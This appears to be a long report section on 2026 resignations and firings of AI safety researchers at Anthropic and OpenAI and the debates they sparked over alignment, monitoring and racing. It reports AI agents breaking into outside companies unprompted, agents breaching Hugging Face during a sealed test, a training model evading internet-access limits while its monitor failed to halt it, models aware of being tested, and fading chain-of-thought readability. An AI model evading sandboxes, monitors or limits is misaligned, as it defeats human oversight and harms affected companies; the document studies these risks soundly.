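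The next day Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. This is consistent with his opening line only if he thinks it irresponsible to take part in the race at all, however carefully a company behaves. He worried that a lab under pressure might later "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also said models had become harder to monitor, and that their awareness of being tested was now "just a daily fact" of working with them. Outsiders can check that observation, and Jan Leike's team had already found and reduced the same awareness in Claude Opus 4.5.

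Coxon said that leaving was not necessarily the answer and that former colleagues who stayed should push harder from inside, according to The Free Press Journal. He himself was leaving the industry altogether, The Next Web reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

### The equity he gave up

Coxon told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares don't begin to vest until six, so he left without any. His grant may have been worth a lot, since Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that, according to Nolan, could approach $2 trillion, but Axios did not report its value.

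Daniel Kokotajlo had taken a different kind of risk, because OpenAI threatened to cancel equity he had already earned. Coxon lost only what anyone who quits that early would lose. Still, he would have been richer if he had waited two months to post the same thread, which is good evidence that he meant it. Leaving early also meant, as he pointed out, that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" with talk of all-powerful AI. He kept his equity in OpenAI, but his thread criticized OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic.

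### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but added that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. The Next Web reproduces both posts.

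Hubinger's figure covers a longer period than Coxon's claim. Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", a little over four years away, while Hubinger referred to the next ten years. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before 2031. Hubinger probably doesn't think the risk is spread evenly, since it depends on when superintelligence arrives, but the example shows why the two time frames should not be merged. The technology blogger paddo (2026) merges them in the summary of *I Agree With Jacob*, an account of the affair, which gives Hubinger's estimate as more than 10% "this decade".

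The Free Press Journal also makes the estimate conditional, presenting it as the risk without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The words that other outlets quote don't include this condition. The Journal attributes a 70% estimate, on the same condition, to Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI.

All of these numbers are estimates. Nolan compares Hubinger's with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from AI, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. So Hubinger's estimate isn't eccentric, though it is more alarming than the survey figures if those had no ten-year limit. It also concerns future systems, and in his 2025 essay he called most current language models pretty well aligned.

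### Marks's reply

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a longer answer in a personal capacity. Like Coxon, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He added that this could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He also wrote that developers continue partly because of commercial incentives, which Coxon had not mentioned, and not only because they fear that a less responsible competitor will develop the technology first.

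Marks wrote that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have "nothing that can robustly align them". Developers cannot program a model's behaviour the way they program ordinary software. As examples of what can go wrong, he cited the summer's break-ins, in which models attacked real companies although no one had asked them to.

He then described the plan, "insofar as there is a plan". Developers hope to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. This resembles the automated researcher that Leike proposed at OpenAI and still hopes to build, but Marks says explicitly that the plan depends on each generation of AI aligning the next.

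Suppose, as a made-up example, that each generation of AI has a 5% chance of failing to align the next, and nobody notices or repairs a failure. After ten generations, the chance that every handover has worked is about 60%. If each generation is instead half as likely to fail as the one before, that chance stays above about 90% however many generations follow. The plan therefore depends heavily on each generation being better at aligning its successor than the last. Even then, most of the risk lies in the first few handovers, when people still have only the methods that nudge.

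This helps explain how Hubinger could write that Anthropic had no plan while Marks described one. Leike is more hopeful than either of them. In January he thought the approach was closer to working. Marks, writing after the July break-ins, sounded much less sure that models good enough to start the process existed.

### Why the replies matter more than the resignation

Hubinger and Marks made the clearest technical claims in this record, though neither resigned. A new chief executive and an unlimited budget would not immediately give Anthropic a method for robust alignment. Neither man was complaining about Anthropic, and Hubinger said it was doing its best, so readers can't attribute his pessimism to a dispute over computing power, a broken promise or a contract he disliked.

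Both men also work on the problem for a living. William Saunders and Adler had made similar claims in 2024 and 2025, but Saunders had left a disbanded team, and Adler's expertise was in testing models. Hubinger is responsible for much of the work whose progress he was describing. His claim that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is close to a statement of fact about his own job. "Not clearly on track" is more of a judgement, since alignment researchers have no special knowledge of when superintelligence will arrive.

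They had some reason to exaggerate. Alignment research attracts people who already fear AI, and their teams get more money and attention if others share that fear. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, mentions another suspicion, that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. That would explain a boast about dangerous capabilities better than these posts, since few investors will be pleased to read, weeks before a possible share sale, that the company does not know how to control what it is trying to build.

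Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", Lichtenberg reports. The day before Coxon's thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Two of OpenAI's safety staff posted that they too thought the labs should slow down, according to paddo. These people mostly confirmed that the fear is common inside the labs. Only Hubinger and Marks went into much detail about what alignment researchers can and cannot do.

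### What the critics said

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, was angry about the replies more than the resignation. In Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the argument is that "AI" is too broad a word for what alarms these researchers. He thinks they are really worried about one kind of agent, which has four features:

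- It has tools and information for hacking.
- Its developers have removed the model's usual refusals to help with dangerous requests.
- Few or no checks limit the actions it can carry out.
- It runs for a long time, sometimes days, without supervision, and its program tells it never to give up.

Ordinary coding agents lack these features, and Newport notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of their work and found no high-severity incidents. He proposes that the labs stop building the dangerous kind, and says they would give up almost nothing by doing so because customers want other things. He does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven, but he thinks they could still do a great deal of harm.

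Newport is right that the summer's attacks happened in unusual conditions. They are weak evidence about how an office assistant will behave, and better testing rules could prevent some repeats. He is less convincing about Hubinger, whose post was about superintelligence and did not mention hacking agents. If Newport is right that this technology can't lead to superintelligence, most of Hubinger's fear is misplaced, but Newport gives little argument for that claim.

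The line Newport draws may also be hard to maintain. Labs want agents that can work for days without help, partly so that the agents can do AI research, and a useful agent needs powerful tools. Removing the hacking tools and restoring the refusals would still leave an agent that works for long periods with little supervision and a good deal of freedom. Newport doesn't give enough support for the claim that nobody would pay for such an agent.

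He also misreports the replies when he writes that the Anthropic employees declared they had no interest in stopping. Marks wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down" and that he had signed the pacing letter for that reason. A fairer complaint would be that they keep coming to work even though they want to slow down. Marks answered that he hopes his safety research makes extinction less likely.

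Other critics thought Coxon had added little. Gizmodo called his message "not-at-all breaking news" and noted that he had admitted he was revealing no secrets. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that he had left the public anxious and unsure what to do. His thread does contain proposals, including a temporary ban and a request to researchers at the labs, but hardly anything an ordinary reader could act on.

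Some critics questioned Coxon's standing. His opening post could give the impression of long experience at both companies, but he had spent only a few months at Anthropic. According to paddo, some put it at six weeks. paddo also recounts that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three accounts on AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. That suggests Coxon had arranged publicity in advance, which is normal and doesn't affect whether his message is true. His short stay is a better objection to what he wrote about Anthropic, but the replies from Hubinger, Marks and Benton largely answer it because all three still worked there.

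By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, against about 6 million for Leike's thread in 2024 and 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's letter in February, but the size of the audience doesn't prove anything either. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had prepared the public for bad news about AI, and cites research on how repetition makes claims seem more plausible. Repetition can have this effect on true claims as well as false ones.

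### Anthropic's response and Amodei's essay

In a brief official response, Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo. That compares Anthropic with its competitors, but even the best safeguards in the industry could be inadequate. The response also does not address Hubinger's point, because safeguards on today's models are not a plan for superintelligence. OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets.

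On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which raised the same concerns about recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies coordinate the pace of development and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. The next day, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

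Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had also objected to private companies making such decisions. In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement therefore "cost nothing and changed nothing", and kept the decision with Anthropic.

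That verdict came a day after the essay and now looks premature. By late November, Anthropic had brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next large pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. This account comes from Zarkesh, by then one of the company's critics. But paddo was right that Anthropic still decided for itself how far to slow down.

It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused. The Free Press Journal credits him with helping bring lab leaders, including Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, to agree that they should pace development. But over 1,000 employees had asked for much the same in July, Pachocki had spoken the day before, and the break-ins had given every lab a reason to reconsider. Coxon probably made it easier for executives to say publicly what they were already discussing.

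In Washington, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill he had already been working on, which would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The signatories of the pacing letter had addressed it to the government, but the Trump administration continued to resist restrictions. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the administration had just persuaded the other G20 members to support a lighter approach to regulation, and that the president talked about beating China when asked about safety.

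### Zarkesh's argument

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research computer use, which means training a model to operate a computer as a person would. He left around late August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He says hundreds of later conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media strengthened his doubts. He published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* on 26 November and updated it on 1 December.

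Zarkesh does not accuse Anthropic's leaders of greed or dishonesty. He believes that the company hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. His argument is that those good intentions, combined with a low opinion of everyone else, can justify almost any acceleration:

1. Anthropic's staff believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to handle AGI well.
2. If so, keeping Anthropic ahead is a way of doing good.
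3. A compromise on safety that keeps the company ahead then seems justified, and a precaution that might let it fall behind has to meet a very high standard.
4. The reasoning works only if the rivals are much worse, so people at Anthropic have a reason to go on thinking badly of them.

The last step is the most original part of the letter, and some invented numbers make it clearer. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if Anthropic leads the race, and that by hurrying it can raise its chance of leading from 50% to 70%. How much that is worth depends on how dangerous the rival is:

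| | Disaster is 30% likely if a rival leads | Disaster is 12% likely if a rival leads |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk if Anthropic does not hurry | 20% | 11% |
| Overall risk if Anthropic hurries | 16% | 10.6% |
| Benefit of hurrying | 4 points | 0.4 points |

Hurrying also adds some danger because it leaves everyone less time for safety work. If it adds 2 points, Anthropic should hurry when its rivals are reckless but not when they are nearly as careful as it is. An employee who comes to think better of OpenAI therefore has to think worse of his own work. Zarkesh writes that people whose identities rest on altruism find this extraordinarily uncomfortable, and that he did not see how much it had affected his own reasoning until he left.

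The table doesn't account for other labs, which can make the same calculation. If OpenAI's staff think as badly of Anthropic as Anthropic's staff think of them, both companies hurry, neither gains a lead, and the extra danger from hurrying remains. Zarkesh describes a race that could happen even between companies run entirely by people trying to protect the world, whereas Adler's requires companies that want to win for their own sake.

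Someone at Anthropic could answer that having a motive to think badly of a rival doesn't make the rival trustworthy. OpenAI's agents carried out the worst of the summer's known attacks, and several of its former staff have described broken promises. People who quit also have a motive to believe that the company they left is doing harm. But Coxon made a similar observation after only four months at Anthropic, telling Axios of "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that could help to justify pushing ahead.

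### His evidence and the dropped commitment to pause

Zarkesh's main evidence is how Anthropic's strategy changed. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He joined in 2024, so he can't have seen the earliest changes himself, but Neel Nanda, who left in 2022, had also thought Anthropic too willing to push capabilities forward.

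He gives two examples of safety policies that gave way to competition. One concerns zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI company does not store what its business customers send. Anthropic decided to stop offering it, then reversed the decision. He counts the reversal as a loss for safety, presumably because stored data makes misuse easier to investigate, though business customers have good reasons to want privacy.

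The other example is much more serious. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. It removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The news site Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This fits Zarkesh's account closely. A company with a comfortable lead can pause without losing much. The temptation to skip safety work is strongest when several labs are level, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue. The familiar argument for the change is that a lab which pauses alone hands the lead to someone less careful and makes nobody safer. That may well be true, but it was also true when Anthropic made the promise, and outsiders had taken the promise as a sign that the company would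 accept falling behind.

Zarkesh nevertheless praises much of what Anthropic has done since, including its alignment research, its work on regulation, the precedents it has set for transparency, the outside evaluators and the delayed pretraining run. The delay is some evidence against his theory, because it is the kind of sacrifice he says the company had become reluctant to make. But it came after two months of break-ins and public pressure, and because it was voluntary, Anthropic is not obliged to repeat it.

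He still finds it hard to justify the company's overall effect on the world. He thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself and by pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. He argues that it has also helped Chinese labs through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. He also blames its "dogmatic and hawkish views" of competitors and of China for hampering cooperation. These are claims about what would have happened without Anthropic, and he offers no way to measure them. Chinese developers could have distilled OpenAI's models instead, and OpenAI was already moving quickly before Anthropic existed.

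Nearly all of Zarkesh's letter is about leadership, specifically its strategy. He says almost nothing about whether alignment is solvable. The letter would make just as much sense to a reader who thought the technical problem was nearly solved, as long as they agreed that racing was dangerous.

### Agreeing on a pace

Zarkesh is most worried about what happens when the labs negotiate a slowdown. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so base models with lower perplexity are generally more capable. In principle, labs could agree to limit how fast perplexity falls.

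Companies usually guard these figures closely, and Zarkesh calls their release a true olive branch, since OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. But he also notes that OpenAI may prefer a limit based on perplexity out of self-interest, and that perplexity is a very rough guide to danger because it leaves out later reinforcement learning, alignment training and the filters around a finished model. Two models with identical losses could differ enormously in capability and safety. Shared tests of capability and alignment would be more direct measures, but he thinks they may be too hard to run because model failures are becoming harder to measure.

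Every mechanism will therefore have real flaws, and every lab will be able to find respectable reasons to reject mechanisms that hurt it. Outside evaluators would help, but in unclear cases each lab would still have to trust the others to keep to the spirit of the agreement. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will find such trust especially hard, because its case for racing rests on distrust, and that it may be unable to tell its safety objections from its commercial ones. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) draws a related point from the letter, that Anthropic's high standards will have little influence on labs it doesn't trust or talk to. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly by early December.

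## David Robinson on OpenAI's safety culture, October 2026

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He explained why in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Coxon had trained models, whereas Robinson had written public reports on their risks. Robinson thought OpenAI was too careless for the systems it now builds. He also claimed that nobody knows how to align much more capable ones, and he was unusually clear that this was a separate problem.

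### Robinson's position at OpenAI

In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length in his newsletter thezvi, adds that Robinson was the lead writer of the report on GPT-6 Astra.

Press accounts differ on David Robinson's title. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* describes him as the leader of the Safety Systems team, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* identifies Johannes Heidecke, who announced his departure in July, as its leader. Robinson led the team's work on transparency, according to 24 Chasa's *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ*, a Bulgarian article based on Bloomberg's reporting.

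Robinson trained as a lawyer and consulted for the White House science office before he joined OpenAI in 2023. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his team as the link between the people who build the models and the public. In that job he saw up close how the company behaved before a launch, but he knew about alignment research mostly second-hand.

Talking Points Memo reports that Robinson arrived at OpenAI doubting both the boosters of AI and the prophets of doom, and that after three years he could no longer be sure the arguments for catastrophic risk were wrong. Joshua Achiam, who once led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, recalled that Robinson had no pre-formed opinions about existential risk. These accounts make it harder to dismiss him as someone who took the job because he already feared AI. Talking Points Memo raises the opposite worry, that after three years inside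 a company a person absorbs many of its assumptions.

### The case against trial and error

Robinson's argument about culture has four steps:

1. OpenAI grew by trial and error, which it calls iterative deployment.
2. This method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", because the company often learns about a weakness only when something goes wrong.
3. The failures get bigger as systems become more capable. A faulty chatbot gives a bad answer, while a faulty agent can break into another company's computers.
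4. Learning this way therefore becomes too dangerous at some point, and he thinks AI has reached it. Frontier labs now need layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, as nuclear power plants and busy airports have.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the second and third steps from the essay. Robinson said in a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that OpenAI's method had worked well for chatbots.

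"Guarantees" is a little strong, because a lab that finds a weakness in a sealed test can learn from it without hurting anyone. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be sealed, which supports Robinson's view of trial and error in general. Slower product launches would not have been enough, because the damage happened before any launch.

The third step depends on how quickly failures become rarer and how quickly the average harm per failure grows. If OpenAI's fixes halved the number of failures each year while the average harm tripled, total harm would still rise by half annually. If the average harm grew by only half, total harm would fall by a quarter. There are too few known incidents to measure either rate, though the change from bad answers to break-ins suggests that the harm per failure has been growing quickly.

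Robinson criticized OpenAI's safety culture for extreme confidence and haste, but called his colleagues capable people who were trying to make the right decisions. In a passage that Mint quotes, he wrote that a culture of extreme confidence produces a safety approach that starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". On The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast, he described the pace inside OpenAI as frenetic and the staff as close to exhaustion. According to Infobae, he said the company kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while continuing to train and deploy them.

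The same haste led Robinson to leave. He could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but his team was too busy developing and testing systems to attempt large changes. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that he came to believe companies also needed outside pressure. His complaint is therefore partly about resources, though the essay is mostly about culture.

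### What labs could copy from airports and nuclear plants

On the radio, Robinson explained redundancy with the example of an aircraft mechanic. If the mechanic has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, fail-safes stop the mistake from becoming a disaster. He said that AI companies don't have that kind of infrastructure yet, and that governments could make it an expectation.

Robinson also wanted labs to use people who know how to build a safety culture. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, or of helping the financial system grow without collapsing. Mowshowitz doesn't know of any such hires at Anthropic or Google either.

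One incident in the essay shows what such people might have changed. OpenAI tightened its precautions after its agents took unauthorised actions in a test that summer, but a model in training then got around the limits on its internet access. 24 Chasa reports that the monitoring system alerted staff but did not stop the model automatically, as it should have. A nuclear reactor has a protection system that shuts it down when certain readings pass a limit, even if no one in the control room has noticed the alarm. OpenAI could adopt the same principle without learning anything new about how models think.

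The comparison with reactors and airports fits less well where the model may be working against the safeguards. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. But if a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a trick that defeats all three, they will fail together about once in 1,000 attempts. Reactors don't look for such tricks, and although hijackers do, they are not much cleverer than the airport's guards.

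Reactor engineers also know a great deal about how reactors can fail. They can calculate how hot the fuel will get if a pump stops, and add enough cooling. Careful planning works best against failures that people have anticipated. Nobody can make a similar calculation for a new AI model, because researchers don't know which training methods will produce a model that deceives them, or when.

Aviation learned much of what it knows from crashes, so airlines have used a kind of trial and error too. AI labs could copy the airlines' habit of investigating accidents and near misses, then changing procedures across the whole industry. Labs would still learn by trial and error, but they would repeat fewer errors. Some AI failures might also be too large to learn from, whereas the harm from a single plane crash is limited.

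Robinson did not claim that redundancy would be enough. He pointed out on the radio that labs keep a model in a sandbox, a sealed environment, while also training it in skills that make it good at escaping. If the model gets better at escaping than people are at containing it, he said, "we need it to want to do the right thing." That is an alignment problem, and the comparison with airports offers little help in solving it.

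### Alignment as a science problem

Robinson told Klein that alignment was a science problem, not an engineering problem. He said the trouble was that "we don't know how," not a shortage of resources or effort. An engineering problem, such as building a longer bridge, requires people to apply principles they already understand, whereas in a science problem they lack the principles, and careful work with existing methods may not produce them.

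Robinson made a strictly technical claim by ruling out resources and effort. His claim about culture is different, because better managers could quite soon hire a nuclear safety engineer or connect a monitor to an off switch.

The essay's two demands reflect this division. Robinson first asked companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He then asked for "new science" to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is looking, before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's. A reader who thinks alignment is nearly solved should still accept the first demand, since even a well-aligned model needs a working monitor, and a reader who considers OpenAI perfectly careful could still accept the second.

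The second demand would have much larger consequences. If labs took it literally, they would have to stop making models much more capable until the science was ready, and nobody knows when that would be. According to The Indian Express, Robinson also warned that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment. This warning is about pace and does not amount to a claim that the field is off track.

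Jan Leike's experience at Anthropic is the best evidence against Robinson's view. Fairly small changes to training almost eliminated harmful actions in his team's tests, which looks more like engineering. Robinson could reply that these were tests, and that he was asking how models behave when nobody is observing them.

Robinson's remark about resources also needs qualifying. OpenAI's Superalignment team had struggled to get computing power in 2024, so at least one lab could have tried harder. More money might also bring a scientific answer sooner, even if it can't buy one immediately. Robinson is well informed on this question but not an expert, and Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks had said much the same with more authority a month earlier.

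### Replies from OpenAI and former colleagues

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure". The company added that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. According to Mint, it also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

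OpenAI does sometimes hold a model back. In the week of the essay, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it found unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. But it launched another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at its developer conference that Tuesday, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. That launch is consistent with Robinson's description of a company that sprints from one release to the next.

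The reply also assumes that OpenAI can tell when a model has become too capable to manage. Robinson's example of the monitor is a reason to doubt this, because the company's safeguards failed shortly after it strengthened them. The published parts of the reply don't mention hiring safety engineers from other industries, which is probably the easiest of his requests to meet.

Achiam largely agreed with Robinson. He called the point about professional safety engineering "substantial and correct", and said practices that had worked for 2025 models could no longer prevent serious incidents. Mowshowitz calls Achiam an OpenAI employee, but Tom's Guide reports that he had already left. He was therefore freer to agree, though he had held senior posts there and knew the culture well.

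Robinson hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the publicity, and said that the decision to speak out was entirely his own. Playtech mentions accusations that some public resignations are part of a coordinated campaign to spread distrust of AI. The people accused have denied this. Hiring a public relations firm is weak evidence of such a campaign and is irrelevant to whether the monitor failed to stop the model.

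### The dispute over iterative deployment

Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until 2024, went further than Robinson. He regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment, which he wrote "maybe briefly made sense" in the days of GPT-3 (2020). An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told him not to regret it. Roon considered the method a massive success and argued that if AI was now too dangerous to scale much further, people would have learned that through iterative deployment.

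Brundage answered that people use the term for very different things. He did not regret getting some real-world experience with a system instead of keeping it in the lab forever. He objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, because this speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. He thought he should have foreseen that the term would give "license to sloppiness".

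A company learns from a release only if the result could surprise it. If OpenAI already knows that a model sometimes ignores instructions, releasing it mainly shows how much the flaw harms users. But a company can always say it expects to learn something else, so it would help if the company wrote down beforehand what it hopes to learn and what result would make it withdraw the model.

Roon is right that experience can reveal dangers nobody predicted. But the break-ins that alarmed people in 2026 mostly happened during internal tests and training, so public deployment did little to reveal them. His argument also holds only while failures are recoverable. Even if another round of trial and error would teach researchers a great deal, it might not be worth the risk when the possible loss is very large.

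### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz welcomed Robinson's essay and agreed that OpenAI's safety culture was badly broken, but objected that ordinary safety engineering, however good, would not be enough for superintelligence. He thought Robinson was asking for what labs had needed six months earlier rather than what they would need six months later. He also disagreed with Robinson that the need was new, arguing that a company has to prepare for its next systems as well as its present ones.

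The objection is strong against the first half of Robinson's programme, because a containment system with several layers may still fail against something that understands every layer better than its designers do. It is weaker against the whole programme, since Robinson also asked for new science, as Mowshowitz acknowledges. They disagree mainly about how soon that science becomes urgent.

Mowshowitz also describes Robinson as not very worried about existential risk, but in the radio interview Robinson said that loss of control worried him most. He feared that a system might pursue its own agenda and be good enough at hacking to resist attempts to shut it down. He thought this was still "a little ways out" and spoke of attacks on power and water supplies as the nearer danger.

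Their disagreement makes little difference to what a lab should do first. If dangerous systems arrive later than Mowshowitz expects, good engineering will prevent many smaller accidents in the meantime. If they arrive sooner, a lab that cannot make its monitors work will be in an even worse position. The main risk in Robinson's approach is that a lab might install the extra safeguards, feel safer and then speed up development.

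### The three researchers OpenAI fired that week

On 1 October, two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers who worked on safety or alignment: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the firings and Robinson's resignation.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach. METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days in OpenAI's offices, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases. Balesni tested models for misalignment and worked with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable.

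OpenAI said publicly that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Sources told The Wall Street Journal that the three had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, the researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. They responded in posts on X and in an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

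| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |

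In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking a story to The Information about new, less readable model designs. They said the story had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They had heard a rumour about a board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them. In a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and invited the company to write to the three of them with any specific concerns.

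OpenAI responded on 9 October with a note from its research leaders. They said the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but did not say what it was. They also said that they had never fired anyone for raising concerns and were extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. The three fired researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but the leaders said contracts with outside safety assessors were nearly ready. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the note.

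Three different reasons for three simultaneous firings look suspicious, but an investigation into one leak might also search several people's records and find a separate breach in each. OpenAI's refusal to give details doesn't settle the matter, since a company would have legal reasons to say little whether its case was good or bad. Some of the claims would be easy to check, because Wang's requests to the IT department should still exist. So should any written rules on contact with METR, although according to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation.

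According to the letter, the industry does not yet know how to develop or deploy models safely if it cannot monitor them, and monitoring is getting harder. This claim doesn't depend on who is right about the firings. Understanding AI explains that a recent change at OpenAI lets models do more thinking before they write each piece of their chain of thought, so the text may reveal less. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly called this kind of monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse.

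### The 2024 firings and how to weigh a dismissal

In April 2024, OpenAI had fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Izmailov had moved from that team to research on reasoning. The first reports did not make clear what they had allegedly leaked. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reports that OpenAI had advertised for an "insider risk" investigator that January.

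In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a sensitive detail. He also said OpenAI had earlier given him a warning for sending board members a memo about its weak security, and that it cited the memo when it fired him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. His case resembles Balesni's, since both men said they had removed sensitive material before seeking outside advice, and OpenAI treated their outside contacts as a breach.

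People who are fired, unlike those who resign, have not chosen to give up money or influence. They have a reason to describe the firing as punishment for speaking up, and the employer has an equally strong reason to deny it. A dismissal is therefore much weaker evidence about a company's safety than a resignation, unless documents or neutral witnesses support one side.

This discount should not apply to what the three researchers said before they lost their jobs. On 10 September Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Both still had salaries to lose, so their posts deserve about as much weight as similar ones from Hubinger and Marks.

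The firings may discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right. Employees cannot see the secret evidence, so they have to guess whether a conversation with an outside researcher might cost them their jobs. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people still at OpenAI had not commented. Their silence could mean they were afraid, accepted the company's account, or didn't know what had happened.

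## Who left quietly, who stayed and how many went

Most people who leave a frontier lab publish little or nothing about their reasons. Some write a friendly goodbye and some join a competitor, while other staff stay and change jobs inside the company. Those who resign with a public warning are a self-selected group, so their statements may not represent what safety staff think overall.

### Friendly farewells in 2024

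John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, left for Anthropic in August 2024, about three months after Jan Leike's thread, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He came close to contradicting Leike. In a post quoted by NBC DFW, he wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI and that "company leaders have been very committed to investing in this area."

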